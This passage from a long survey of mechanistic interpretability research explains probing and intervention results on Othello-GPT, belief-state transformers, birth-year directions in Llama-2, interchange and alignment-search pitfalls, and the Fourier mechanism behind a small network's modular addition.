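and needs a positive score for black and a negative one for white. The two black cases have the scores a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c. The two white cases have a − b + c and −a + b + c, which also add up to 2c. No choice of a, b and c can make the first pair positive and the second pair negative. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t, which is why Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes succeeded.

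The relative labels also suit the game. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, and the rule is the same for both colours, so the network can use the same weights for both players. Nanda and colleagues found parts of the attention step that read only one player's moves, skipping every second move in the list.

Editing also became simpler, because they could add a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" at every layer instead of adjusting the activation step by step. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit, and erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73. Linear probes had failed earlier because of the labels the researchers chose. The board representation does not seem to be peculiar to one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained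 seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout and encoded it in similar ways.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

An accuracy of 75 percent for black and white sounds like partial success. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gives a way to check, by measuring how much of the headroom above the floor a probe recovers. The researcher chooses in advance which simple description of the input sets the floor, and the ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. The probe's share of the headroom is

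U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

When the target T is a quantity, the score is R², the share of the variation in T that the predictions account for. The floor for a simple description O is then

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

where Var(T | O) is the variation that remains once O is known and E is the average over the data. The ceiling has the same formula with the full input in place of O. For categories such as black, white and empty, Garg uses accuracy instead.

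In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. For the floor, Garg described the board as it would look if no disc had ever changed colour. In the example above, this description has D5 as white. It records who played on each square and how long ago, but anything beyond it requires working out the flips. Classifiers given only this description were right on 80 percent of squares for black, white and empty, and on 81 percent for mine, theirs and empty. Garg's linear probes scored 0.74 and 0.99 on the same two tasks, which gives

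- black and white: (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30
- mine and theirs: (0.99 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.95

Garg reports 0.92 for the second figure, from unrounded scores. The negative result means the black-and-white probe did worse than a classifier with no access to the network, so its score is no evidence of an internal board. About 46 percent of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed randomly between black and white for the rest would score about 0.73. The mine-and-theirs probe recovers most of what the flips add.

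These results depend on the floor chosen. When Garg's description contained only the square's position and the move number, the floor fell to 0.62, and the same black-and-white probe appeared to recover 33 percent of the headroom. Adding rough guesses about flips to the description would raise the floor above 0.80. The size of the probe's training set also matters. Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white scored 0.89 and recovered 45 percent of the headroom, but it was trained on only about 4,700 positions per square. Li and colleagues' probe was right on 98.3 percent of squares, which would recover about nine tenths of the same headroom.

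The ceiling matters more when the input doesn't fully determine the answer. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies whose true effects differed by an unknown amount, and probed them for a quantity that depends on this amount. When each study had more noise, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less information, not because the network's encoding had got worse. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 78 percent of the gap between them on the original data and 82 percent on the noisier data.

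### From the board to the rules

Recovering the board is different from recovering the rules. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines a game by a starting board B₀, a function V that gives the legal moves on any board, and a function U that gives the next board after a move. The current board is the game's state, and V and U are its rules. The editing experiments mainly test V, because they change the state and check whether the network predicts the moves that V allows. They provide little evidence about U, because the edit replaces the board the network had computed.

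A person would apply U once for each move. Othello-GPT can't do this, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. Nanda and colleagues found that it encodes which discs the latest move has flipped. When they subtracted the direction for "flipped" at one of those squares, the network mostly predicted moves that would have been legal without that flip. Measured against those moves, its predictions averaged 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 before the edit. This shows that the network uses information about the latest update, but not how it computes that information.

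The network may make some predictions without using the whole board. Nanda and colleagues applied the network's final output step to every layer to see where the legal moves first appeared. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this happened more often towards the end. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a cruder method may be enough. Editing the board still worked in this part of the game, cutting the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network therefore seems to combine at least two ways of finding legal moves.

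### A bag of heuristics?

One proposal is that Othello-GPT updates the board using a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that are each right most of the time, rather than a single procedure. The best-known example is a neuron in one of the first layers that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It shifts the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards the player who has just moved. This is often correct, because a disc placed on the top edge often traps the discs below it. But the move might have trapped discs along a diagonal instead, and other neurons must then outweigh this neuron's error.

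In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues searched for such rules in every layer. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move, to predict how strongly the neuron would respond. A tree might check whether C0 is empty, then whether D1 is "theirs", then whether E2 is "mine". (They number rows, columns and layers from zero.) In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in response for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced the well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed these neurons instead.

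A more specific test relied on the same square being legal for different reasons. For each square, Singh and colleagues chose two lines of discs that would make it legal, found the neurons whose trees matched the first line, and set those neurons to zero. If the trees are right, the square's probability should fall when the first line makes it legal and barely change when only the second does. Across the 48 squares outside the middle sixteen, the probability fell to under 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of positions with the first line and 0.8 percent with only the second. The tenfold difference supports the trees, but the square usually kept much of its probability, so other parts of the network must contribute. Singh and colleagues also point to circuits that carry changes of ownership across moves, which their trees can't describe.

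A collection of local detectors may still amount to a rule. The rule for legal moves can be written as a list of about a thousand lines, each consisting of an empty square, a run of opposing discs and a disc of one's own. A network that checked every line at the same time would look like a collection of unrelated detectors even if it applied V perfectly. This argument is weaker for U, because rules like the one for A4 give wrong answers that other rules have to correct.

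### One board, two openings

Different openings can lead to the same board, and the same continuations are then legal after both. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this into a test that needs only a network's outputs. It rests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages. Two sequences s₁ and s₂ count as the same state exactly when, for every continuation x,

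s₁x is legal if and only if s₂x is legal

Checking only whether a model's next move is legal can miss serious failures. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns, each with room for a thousand discs. A move is legal unless the column is full, so a program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of anything, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

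The Othello test used pairs of openings that led to the same board. The network generated 30 continuations after one opening, and the pair scored zero if the network gave any move in them a probability of 1 percent or less after the other opening. The network trained on random games scored 0.98. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00, the same as an untrained network.

The scoring is strict enough that a network with a few scattered errors could do badly, but a second experiment showed the same difference in play. Vafa and colleagues let each network play games while they replaced some of its moves with random legal ones. With one move in ten replaced, 97 percent of games stayed legal for the network trained on random play, but only 5 percent did for the championship network. Yet Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had decoded about 91 percent of squares correctly from the championship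 network. A probe can therefore decode the board fairly accurately from a network that usually makes illegal moves in games altered this way.

It isn't clear whether the championship network failed because skilled players leave most possible positions unexplored or because it had less than a hundredth as many games to learn from. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Random routes gave better results than shortest routes, but they were also the largest dataset. Researchers have also applied a test of inductive bias to Othello, and the section on planetary orbits explains that test.

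### Two sets of rules in one network

Chawla and colleagues separated the board from the rules by training single networks on two games at once. One pair was ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. The two games have the same starting board and the same rule for which moves are legal (V), but different rules for updating the board (U). Their boards differ only after a move traps three or more discs in one line, so many sequences of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards.

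The network largely shared one board representation between the two games. Probes trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as probes trained on that other game. The board directions for the two games had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 in early and late layers (1 means the same direction). They differed most at the squares whose contents were most likely to differ between the games. Even when Chawla and colleagues gave ordinary Othello a second, scrambled set of move tokens, the two sets of board directions matched closely after a rotation.

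A small part of the network, in layers 4 and 5, carries information about which game is in progress. The researchers pushed these components towards one game or the other on sequences that were legal in both, then measured the probability the network gave to moves that only one of the games allowed. Ordinary Othello's share of that probability was 0.48 before the push, rose to 0.68 when they pushed towards ordinary Othello, and fell to 0.01 when they pushed towards NoMidFlip. Pushing a similar component in layer 5 had no effect.

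Two networks could encode a board along the same directions and still update it by different rules. Probes for "mine" and "theirs" would not reveal the difference if researchers tested them only on positions where the rules agree. The same experiment also shows that the mechanism varies with the games. In a third variant, players remove trapped discs instead of flipping them, and almost any random game soon becomes illegal under the rules of ordinary Othello. When a sequence remained legal in both games, the network mostly encoded the ordinary Othello board, and the researchers could shift it towards the variant only by intervening in layers 2 and 3.

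### Signs of an illegal move

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for the rules Othello-GPT had learned by studying how its activations change when a move breaks them. They distinguished three violations: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping any opposing discs, and playing a move that would be legal only for the opponent. The network rarely predicts such moves. The total probability it assigns them rises during the game but reaches only 7.1 percent at move 58. Linear probes on its activations could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and the three violations from one another.

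Cao and colleagues then tried to detect violations without training a probe on labelled examples. They measured how far the activation zₜ moves from one turn to the next:

dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

They compared each step with the average for the same turn in 2,000 legal games, then compared the four steps starting at the suspect move with the four before it. Steps tend to become shorter after an illegal move. For a randomly chosen pair of one illegal and one legal move, this measure ranks the illegal one as more suspicious about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It does best on moves that trap nothing, at about 76 percent, and worst on moves to occupied squares, at about 60 percent. Measuring the steps in the features of a sparse autoencoder raised the overall figure to about 75 percent.

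This evidence is correlational, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. The training data contained no games with illegal moves, so the shorter steps might be a reaction to unfamiliar input in general rather than to a broken rule. Comparing illegal moves with legal but very unusual ones would help separate these explanations. A more direct test would push the activations along the direction for one kind of violation and check whether the network then predicts illegal moves of that kind. Cao and colleagues leave this experiment to future work.

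## Readable but unused information about belief states, birth years and places

In Othello, the moves determine the board exactly, but more often the evidence leaves some doubt about a hidden state, so a good predictor has to track probabilities. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a linear probe to decode such probabilities from a small transformer. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, later tested the same network and found that the most accurate probe's direction had almost no effect on the network's output.

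### Three hidden states

Shai and colleagues produced their training data with a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between states an observer can't see and prints a symbol at each step. Their main example, Mess3, has three states, each with its own letter (A, B or C). At each step it has a 90 percent chance of staying in its state and a 5 percent chance of moving to each of the other two. It then prints the letter of its current state 85 percent of the time and each of the other letters 7.5 percent of the time.

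An observer who knows these numbers can work out the probability of each state from the letters so far. Those three probabilities are the belief state. They are one third each before the first letter, and 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075 after an A.

| State | Belief after A | After the machine's next move | Multiplied by the chance of printing B | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (usually prints A) | 0.850 | 0.773 | 0.058 | 0.36 |
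| 2 (usually prints B) | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.097 | 0.59 |
| 3 (usually prints C) | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.009 | 0.05 |

The last step divides each number by their sum, 0.163, so that the new beliefs add up to one. In general, after the symbol x,

b′ⱼ = Σᵢ bᵢ P(x, j | i) / Σᵢₖ bᵢ P(x, k | i)

where bᵢ is the old belief in state i and P(x, j | i) is the chance that the machine moves from state i to state j and prints x. State 2 is now the most likely, but state 1 keeps a probability of 36 percent because the earlier A still counts.

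Three probabilities that add up to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with activations of 64 numbers to predict the next letter, then fitted a linear probe from its final activations to the three probabilities. The probe's predictions reproduced the fractal, even when it was fitted on 20 percent of the data and tested on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the probe placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

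In Mess3, the belief and the probabilities of the next letter determine each other, so any network that predicts well must carry much the same information as the belief. A second process repeatedly generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. An observer who doesn't know where each group of three begins can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's encodings of these states matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-bit predictions (0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that matter only for later bits, though the probe could recover them only from all the layers together.

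These results show that the beliefs are decodable. Shai and colleagues point out that they did not test whether the network uses those beliefs to carry out the updates.

### Why an accurate probe can point the wrong way

Researchers often fit a linear probe for a quantity by ordinary least squares, which picks the weights that minimise the total squared error. Ridge regression adds a regularisation penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights, which makes the weights smaller but the errors slightly larger.

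Emneby and colleagues worked out how the penalty affects each direction in the activations. They used principal components, which are directions at right angles to one another along which the activations vary without any correlation. With these directions, the probe's weight on each one depends only on that direction:

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

Here cov is the covariance between the activation's coordinate along the direction and the target, σ² is the variance of that coordinate, and n is the number of examples. Setting λ to zero gives least squares. Suppose an activation has one direction with a large variance and one with a tiny variance.

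| Direction | Variance | Covariance with target | Weight by least squares | Weight by ridge, λ/n = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large variance | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Tiny variance | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |

The direction with tiny variance reduces the squared error by only a hundredth as much as the other, yet least squares gives it twenty times the weight. This affects interventions based on the probe. The smallest change to the activation that raises the least-squares probe's reading by 1 is a step of about 0.1, almost entirely along the direction with tiny variance. If the network relies on the other direction, this step will hardly change its output. For the ridge probe, the smallest such change is a step of about 2 along the direction with large variance.

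In a sample of n examples, a direction unrelated to the target typically has a covariance with it of about σσ_f/√n by chance, where σ and σ_f are the standard deviations along the direction and of the target. Least squares divides this covariance by σ² and gives the direction a weight of about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks. Ridge regression with penalty λ prevents this because its denominator cannot fall below λ/n. But a very large penalty can also do harm, since the weights become nearly proportional to the covariances, whether or not the network uses those directions.

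Emneby and colleagues argue that a least-squares probe can predict well on new data and still rely on directions that the network ignores. The instability of least squares is a textbook problem, but the usual worry is that the fitted model will predict badly on new data.

### Interchange and distributed alignment search

Emneby and colleagues tested whether the network uses a direction by interchange, which copies values from a run on a "source" input into a run on a "base" input. They applied it to birth years in Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023. Each prompt gave a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit is the decade. Suppose the base person was born in the 1920s and the source person in the 1980s. Let v be a direction of length 1 that may encode birth year.

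1. Run the model on the source prompt and record the activation's coordinate along v, say 1.5.
2. Run it on the base prompt and record the same coordinate, say −0.5.
3. Add 2v to the base activation. Its coordinate along v is now 1.5, and everything at right angles to v is unchanged.
4. Let the model finish. If it uses v for the birth year, its prediction should move from 2 towards 8.

This procedure tests a direction that the researcher already has. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which finds a direction by training on the results of many interchanges. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that the network might be following, and works out what the algorithm would output if one of its variables took its value from the source. A program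 then rotates the network's activations, replaces a few of the rotated coordinates with those from the source, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. It adjusts the rotation to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible, while keeping the network's weights fixed.

The rotation is necessary because a variable may be spread over several neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that answers "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two neurons, h₁ and h₂, hold the inputs after a rotation of 20 degrees, and it answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), copying the first input from the source into the base should change the algorithm's answer to "true".

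| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
| Base, with h₁ copied from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false |
| Base, with the first rotated coordinate copied | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Copying h₁ fails because the first input affects both neurons. Rotating the activations by −20 degrees turns them back into (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate now gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives the correct answer.

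Interchange accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to take two pairs of objects and answer "true" when both pairs match or neither does. Their method found a rotation with 100 percent accuracy for two variables, one for whether the first pair matches and one for whether the second does. Searching through groups of neurons reached 60 percent at best.

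They also reached 100 percent interchange accuracy with a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The variable was whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But they could split the part of the activation matched to this variable almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. The activation seemed to store the two words rather than the relation between them. A similar attempt to split the variable in the matching network did no better than chance. So even perfect interchange accuracy may not identify the right variable.

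### The effects of each probe

For the Mess3 network, Emneby and colleagues used every sequence of one to eight letters. They pushed the activations along each probe's directions towards a chosen belief, then compared the network's predictions with those the belief implies. For Llama, they used 8,000 people born in the twentieth century and the 4,096-number activation at layer 8. They chose birth years because Heinzerling and Inui had already changed a model's answers about such quantities by moving its activations along a direction. If a probe failed, the cause would therefore be the probe rather than the lack of a usable direction.

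They fitted ridge probes with a range of penalties and kept the one whose interventions worked best. The errors in the table are mean squared errors on the data used for fitting.

| Network and method | Decoding error | Intervention error | Variance along the direction | Angle to alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3, least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Mess3, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
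| Mess3, alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B, least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B, ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B, alignment search | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On both networks, the least-squares probe had the smallest decoding error, but intervening with it barely changed the output. Its intervention error on Llama was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Measured in decades, the model's prediction was typically 3.7 away from the source's birth decade without an intervention, 2.7 with the ridge probe and 2.5 with alignment search, so even the best directions gave only partial control.

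In the Mess3 network, one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5 percent of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Variation that small could be numerical rounding error, though Emneby and colleagues do not determine its source. In Llama, the weight was spread over many directions, which might have had an effect together even if none did alone. The researchers therefore ran alignment search within the 100 directions with the most weight, but still found nothing that changed the output.

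A test on held-out data would have exposed the problem in Llama. The least-squares probe had only 8,000 training examples for 4,096 weights, and its error rose from 0.05 on those examples to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's error on new examples was 0.28. Much of the least-squares probe's failure was therefore overfitting. The Mess3 network gives stronger evidence for the paper's claim, because there the least-squares probe was about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe even on held-out sequences (errors of 0.0004 and 0.0049), yet it had no effect.

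The ridge probes were surprisingly close to the directions found by alignment search, given that two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The ridge probe gave little weight to Llama's most variable direction, which had a variance of 25,570, so it was not simply picking whatever varied most. But Emneby and colleagues used interventions to choose the penalty, and they could not have told from decoding alone which probe to trust. They recommend choosing the penalty this way in general, though their evidence comes from one language model and from probes for continuous quantities, whereas most probes sort inputs into classes.

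### The subspace illusion

Interchange can also give a false positive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first neuron tracks the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

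With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). An interchange along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ changes the base activation to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The interchange takes the difference between the two inputs from h₁ and passes it to the output through h₂, a route the network never uses on its own. The output is still what one would expect if the diagonal carried the input.

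The researchers found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, which can finish a sentence like "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave the milk to" with "Mary". They used alignment search to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first, and found one in an MLP layer that earlier researchers had judged unimportant for the task. Swapping only the activation's component along this direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 47 percent, even though swapping the layer's entire activation did not weaken the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the next step, the reduction fell to 13.5 percent.

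A direction in the residual stream passed the same test. Swapping along it reduced the preference by 141 percent, so the model favoured the wrong name on average. With the ignored part removed, swapping still reduced the preference by 128 percent. Makelov and colleagues think the residual stream is less prone to the illusion than MLP layers. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on anything later, which gives alignment search many unused directions to choose from.

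Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test can also reject a genuine direction. In the three-neuron network, h₃ alone carries the input. When they removed the part of this direction that the output ignores and repeated the swap from 5 into 1, they got 1.8 instead of 5. This shortfall occurs because the shortened vector was left at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 gives 5, but so does rescaling the shortened diagonal. The test therefore can't separate the genuine direction from the illusory one in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their small example, because rotating the three neurons can make the two directions exchange roles.

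The GPT-2 result doesn't depend on that example. Wu and colleagues point out that swapping along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases. They regard this as a failure to find any structure, because their own studies often reach about 85 percent. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a model usually contribute to one answer, so a single part that consistently removes half of the preference still matters. Wu and colleagues also consider the effects of unused directions real facts about the network and see no reason to call them illusions. That view is reasonable for questions about what the network could do under intervention, but a claim about how it normally works needs more evidence.

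The same problem is relevant to the birth-year experiment. Emneby and colleagues say they limited the risk by copying only values that the source activation had. But the swap in the three-neuron network also copies only real values, and the resulting combination still never occurs naturally. Emneby and colleagues intervened in the residual stream, which may offer better protection against this.

### Alignments that fit anything

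Geiger and colleagues allowed only rotations in their alignment search, but a network might store a variable in a more complicated form that takes a nonlinear map to find. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limit on the map, almost any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm with the same inputs and outputs. They assume, among other things, that different inputs have different activations and that the remaining layers can produce every possible output.

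A sufficiently flexible map can act as a look-up table. It can identify the input from the activation, compute any variable the algorithm needs and store it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the map back can choose an activation that makes the network produce the required output. Pimentel and colleagues argue similarly that a powerful enough probe can decode grammar from any activation.

The experiments agreed with the proof. Flexible maps reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on the task with Mary and John in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the matching network, the first layer fitted the algorithm better than later layers when the maps were rotations, which are simpler, but this advantage disappeared with more powerful maps. As training went on, simpler maps became enough for a perfect fit, so the complexity of the map may be informative even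 when the accuracy is not.

One reply is to keep the maps linear until there is a good reason not to. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a variable stored in a nonlinear form, although some variables need several linear dimensions. Othello-GPT seemed to store the black-and-white board nonlinearly until Nanda and colleagues changed the labels. Linearity is a sensible working assumption, but the lack of known exceptions is weak evidence for it because most searches have used linear tools.

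Linear maps can also produce false positives. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" for singular and plural subjects. Suppose one number in its activation is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", and doesn't affect the verb. A second number is −1 for both because they are singular, and the model writes "are" when this number is above zero. Replacing the component of the "man" activation along the diagonal (1, 1) with that of the "woman" activation changes (−3, −1) to (0, 2), so the model writes "the man are". A researcher could wrongly conclude that gender controls the verb.

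Ordinary outputs would expose that mistake, because the model also writes "is" after "the woman". A false account is more dangerous when it also fits the model's normal behaviour. Unlike the illusion in the three-neuron network, this one doesn't require a normally inactive direction, because the model always uses the second number. Alignment search with linear maps found such parasite features in real models, both in grammatical agreement and in two-digit addition. High interchange accuracy is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a network follows an algorithm. Makelov and colleagues had more evidence for their residual-stream direction, because earlier work had traced which parts of GPT-2 send and receive the information about name order.

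### Places and the spelling of their names

Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024) reports linear probes that predict the coordinates of places, and the dates of people, works and headlines, from Llama-2's activations. Garg later calculated a baseline for each of these results from spelling alone. He trained classifiers on the same examples as the original probes, but their only input was which runs of two to four characters each name contains. The table gives R² on held-out names.

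| Target | Spelling alone | Probe on Llama-2-7B | Probe on Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

A classifier can predict many locations from spelling alone because names often include the location, as in the prompt "Iowa's Dallas County". Even so, the probes for places worldwide and in the United States achieved between 63 and 77 percent of the possible improvement over the floor. Llama-2 evidently supplies information about those places that a classifier could not learn from the letters in the training examples.

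For New York City, however, the smaller model's probe did worse than predictions from spelling, and the larger model's score was within the uncertainty of the floor. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might form maps of individual cities. Garg's result doesn't rule this out, but the probe scores no longer support it, because borough names and numbers in the text could explain them. Gurnee and Tegmark's own tests also give it little support, since the probes did only slightly better than chance when a whole borough was held out.

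These comparisons are approximate. A better spelling classifier would raise the floor, and the true ceiling is probably below the 1 that Garg assumed. The comparisons also don't show whether Llama-2 uses the coordinates. Interventions provide evidence that birth years are used, but Emneby and colleagues did not calculate a spelling floor for their names. The floor of 0.60 for historical figures suggests that the spelling of names could explain part of the team's decoding scores too.

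### Readable long before steerable

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied features instead of probes and found a similar gap between what can be read from GPT-2 small and what the model uses. Each of fifteen features responded strongly when a particular name was the right answer to a sentence like the one about Mary and John. With all fifteen removed, the model was still correct on 98 percent of prompts, and more selective features tended to have weaker effects (a correlation of −0.56).

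In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tracked how the gap between what probes can read from a model and what the model answers changed during training. Xun used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies saved at many points in training, and tested six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight points each. The tests covered four kinds of task with a designated right answer. By step 1,000 of 143,000, linear probes could read the target variable almost perfectly at every size. The models' own answers improved much later. The largest model's answers separated the two classes barely better than chance at first, and separated them well only at the end of training.

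Xun then added the probe's direction to the activation and compared the effect on the answer with that of adding random directions of the same length. Adding the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage. The effect went the wrong way in four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, and the right way in one. Chance alone would produce about two clear effects. Adding the direction at greater strength did not help where the first attempt had failed.

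This study tested only one simple edit, adding a probe's direction at a single layer, and used neither interchange nor alignment search. Emneby and colleagues' results suggest that the models may have used the variable along a direction that the probes did not find, which would also explain the failures. The probes scored nearly perfectly at step 1,000, when the model still answered almost at random. The variable may therefore be easy to read from the wording of the prompt, so these scores should be compared with a floor like Garg's.

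## The complete rule a small network learned for modular addition

The Othello experiments found the board represented inside a network but recovered only part of the procedure that updates it. Researchers have got much further with a simpler task, addition modulo a number. Adding modulo 12 means adding as usual and subtracting 12 if the result is 12 or more, just as three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers to add modulo 113 and found a formula that predicts the networks' answers and the effects of removing parts of them.

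### From memorising to generalising

Their main network has one layer, roughly 230,000 weights and 512 neurons in its MLP. It receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. Each number is a separate token, so nothing in the input shows that 6 comes after 5. The researchers trained the network on 30 percent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

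The network soon got every training sum right by memorising them, but it did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent. Power and colleagues had described such late jumps in 2022 and called them grokking. The jump depends on the amount of data and on a pressure towards simpler solutions, usually weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Networks that trained on at least 60 percent of the sums generalised straight away, while those that trained on 10 or 20 percent had still not done so after 40,000 passes.

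### Adding angles

The network places the numbers around several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle k times. The activation stores this position as cos(wa) and sin(wa). Two identities from school trigonometry then give the position of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

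sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Going all the way round a circle leads back to the same point, so the network never has to subtract 113. To score a possible answer c, it uses a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the output layer can store them as weights and compute the score as a weighted sum.

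Take 10 + 3 modulo 12, with k = 1, so that each number is 30 degrees further round the circle than the one before. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866. The number 3 is at 90 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the second gives −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, the position of the number 1. But the wrong answers 0 and 2 score 0.87, close to the maximum of 1. A second circle with k = 5, where each number is 150 degrees further round than the one before, separates them from the right answer.

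| Possible answer | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 or 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 or 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 or 9 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 6 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The network trained by Nanda and colleagues uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. The full rule adds the scores from all five, each with its own weight αₖ:

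score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

### Fitting the formula and removing frequencies

The researchers found these waves with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. A list of 113 numbers can contain 56 different frequencies. Only six were strong in the weights that turn each input number into an activation, and the later parts of the network used five of those six.

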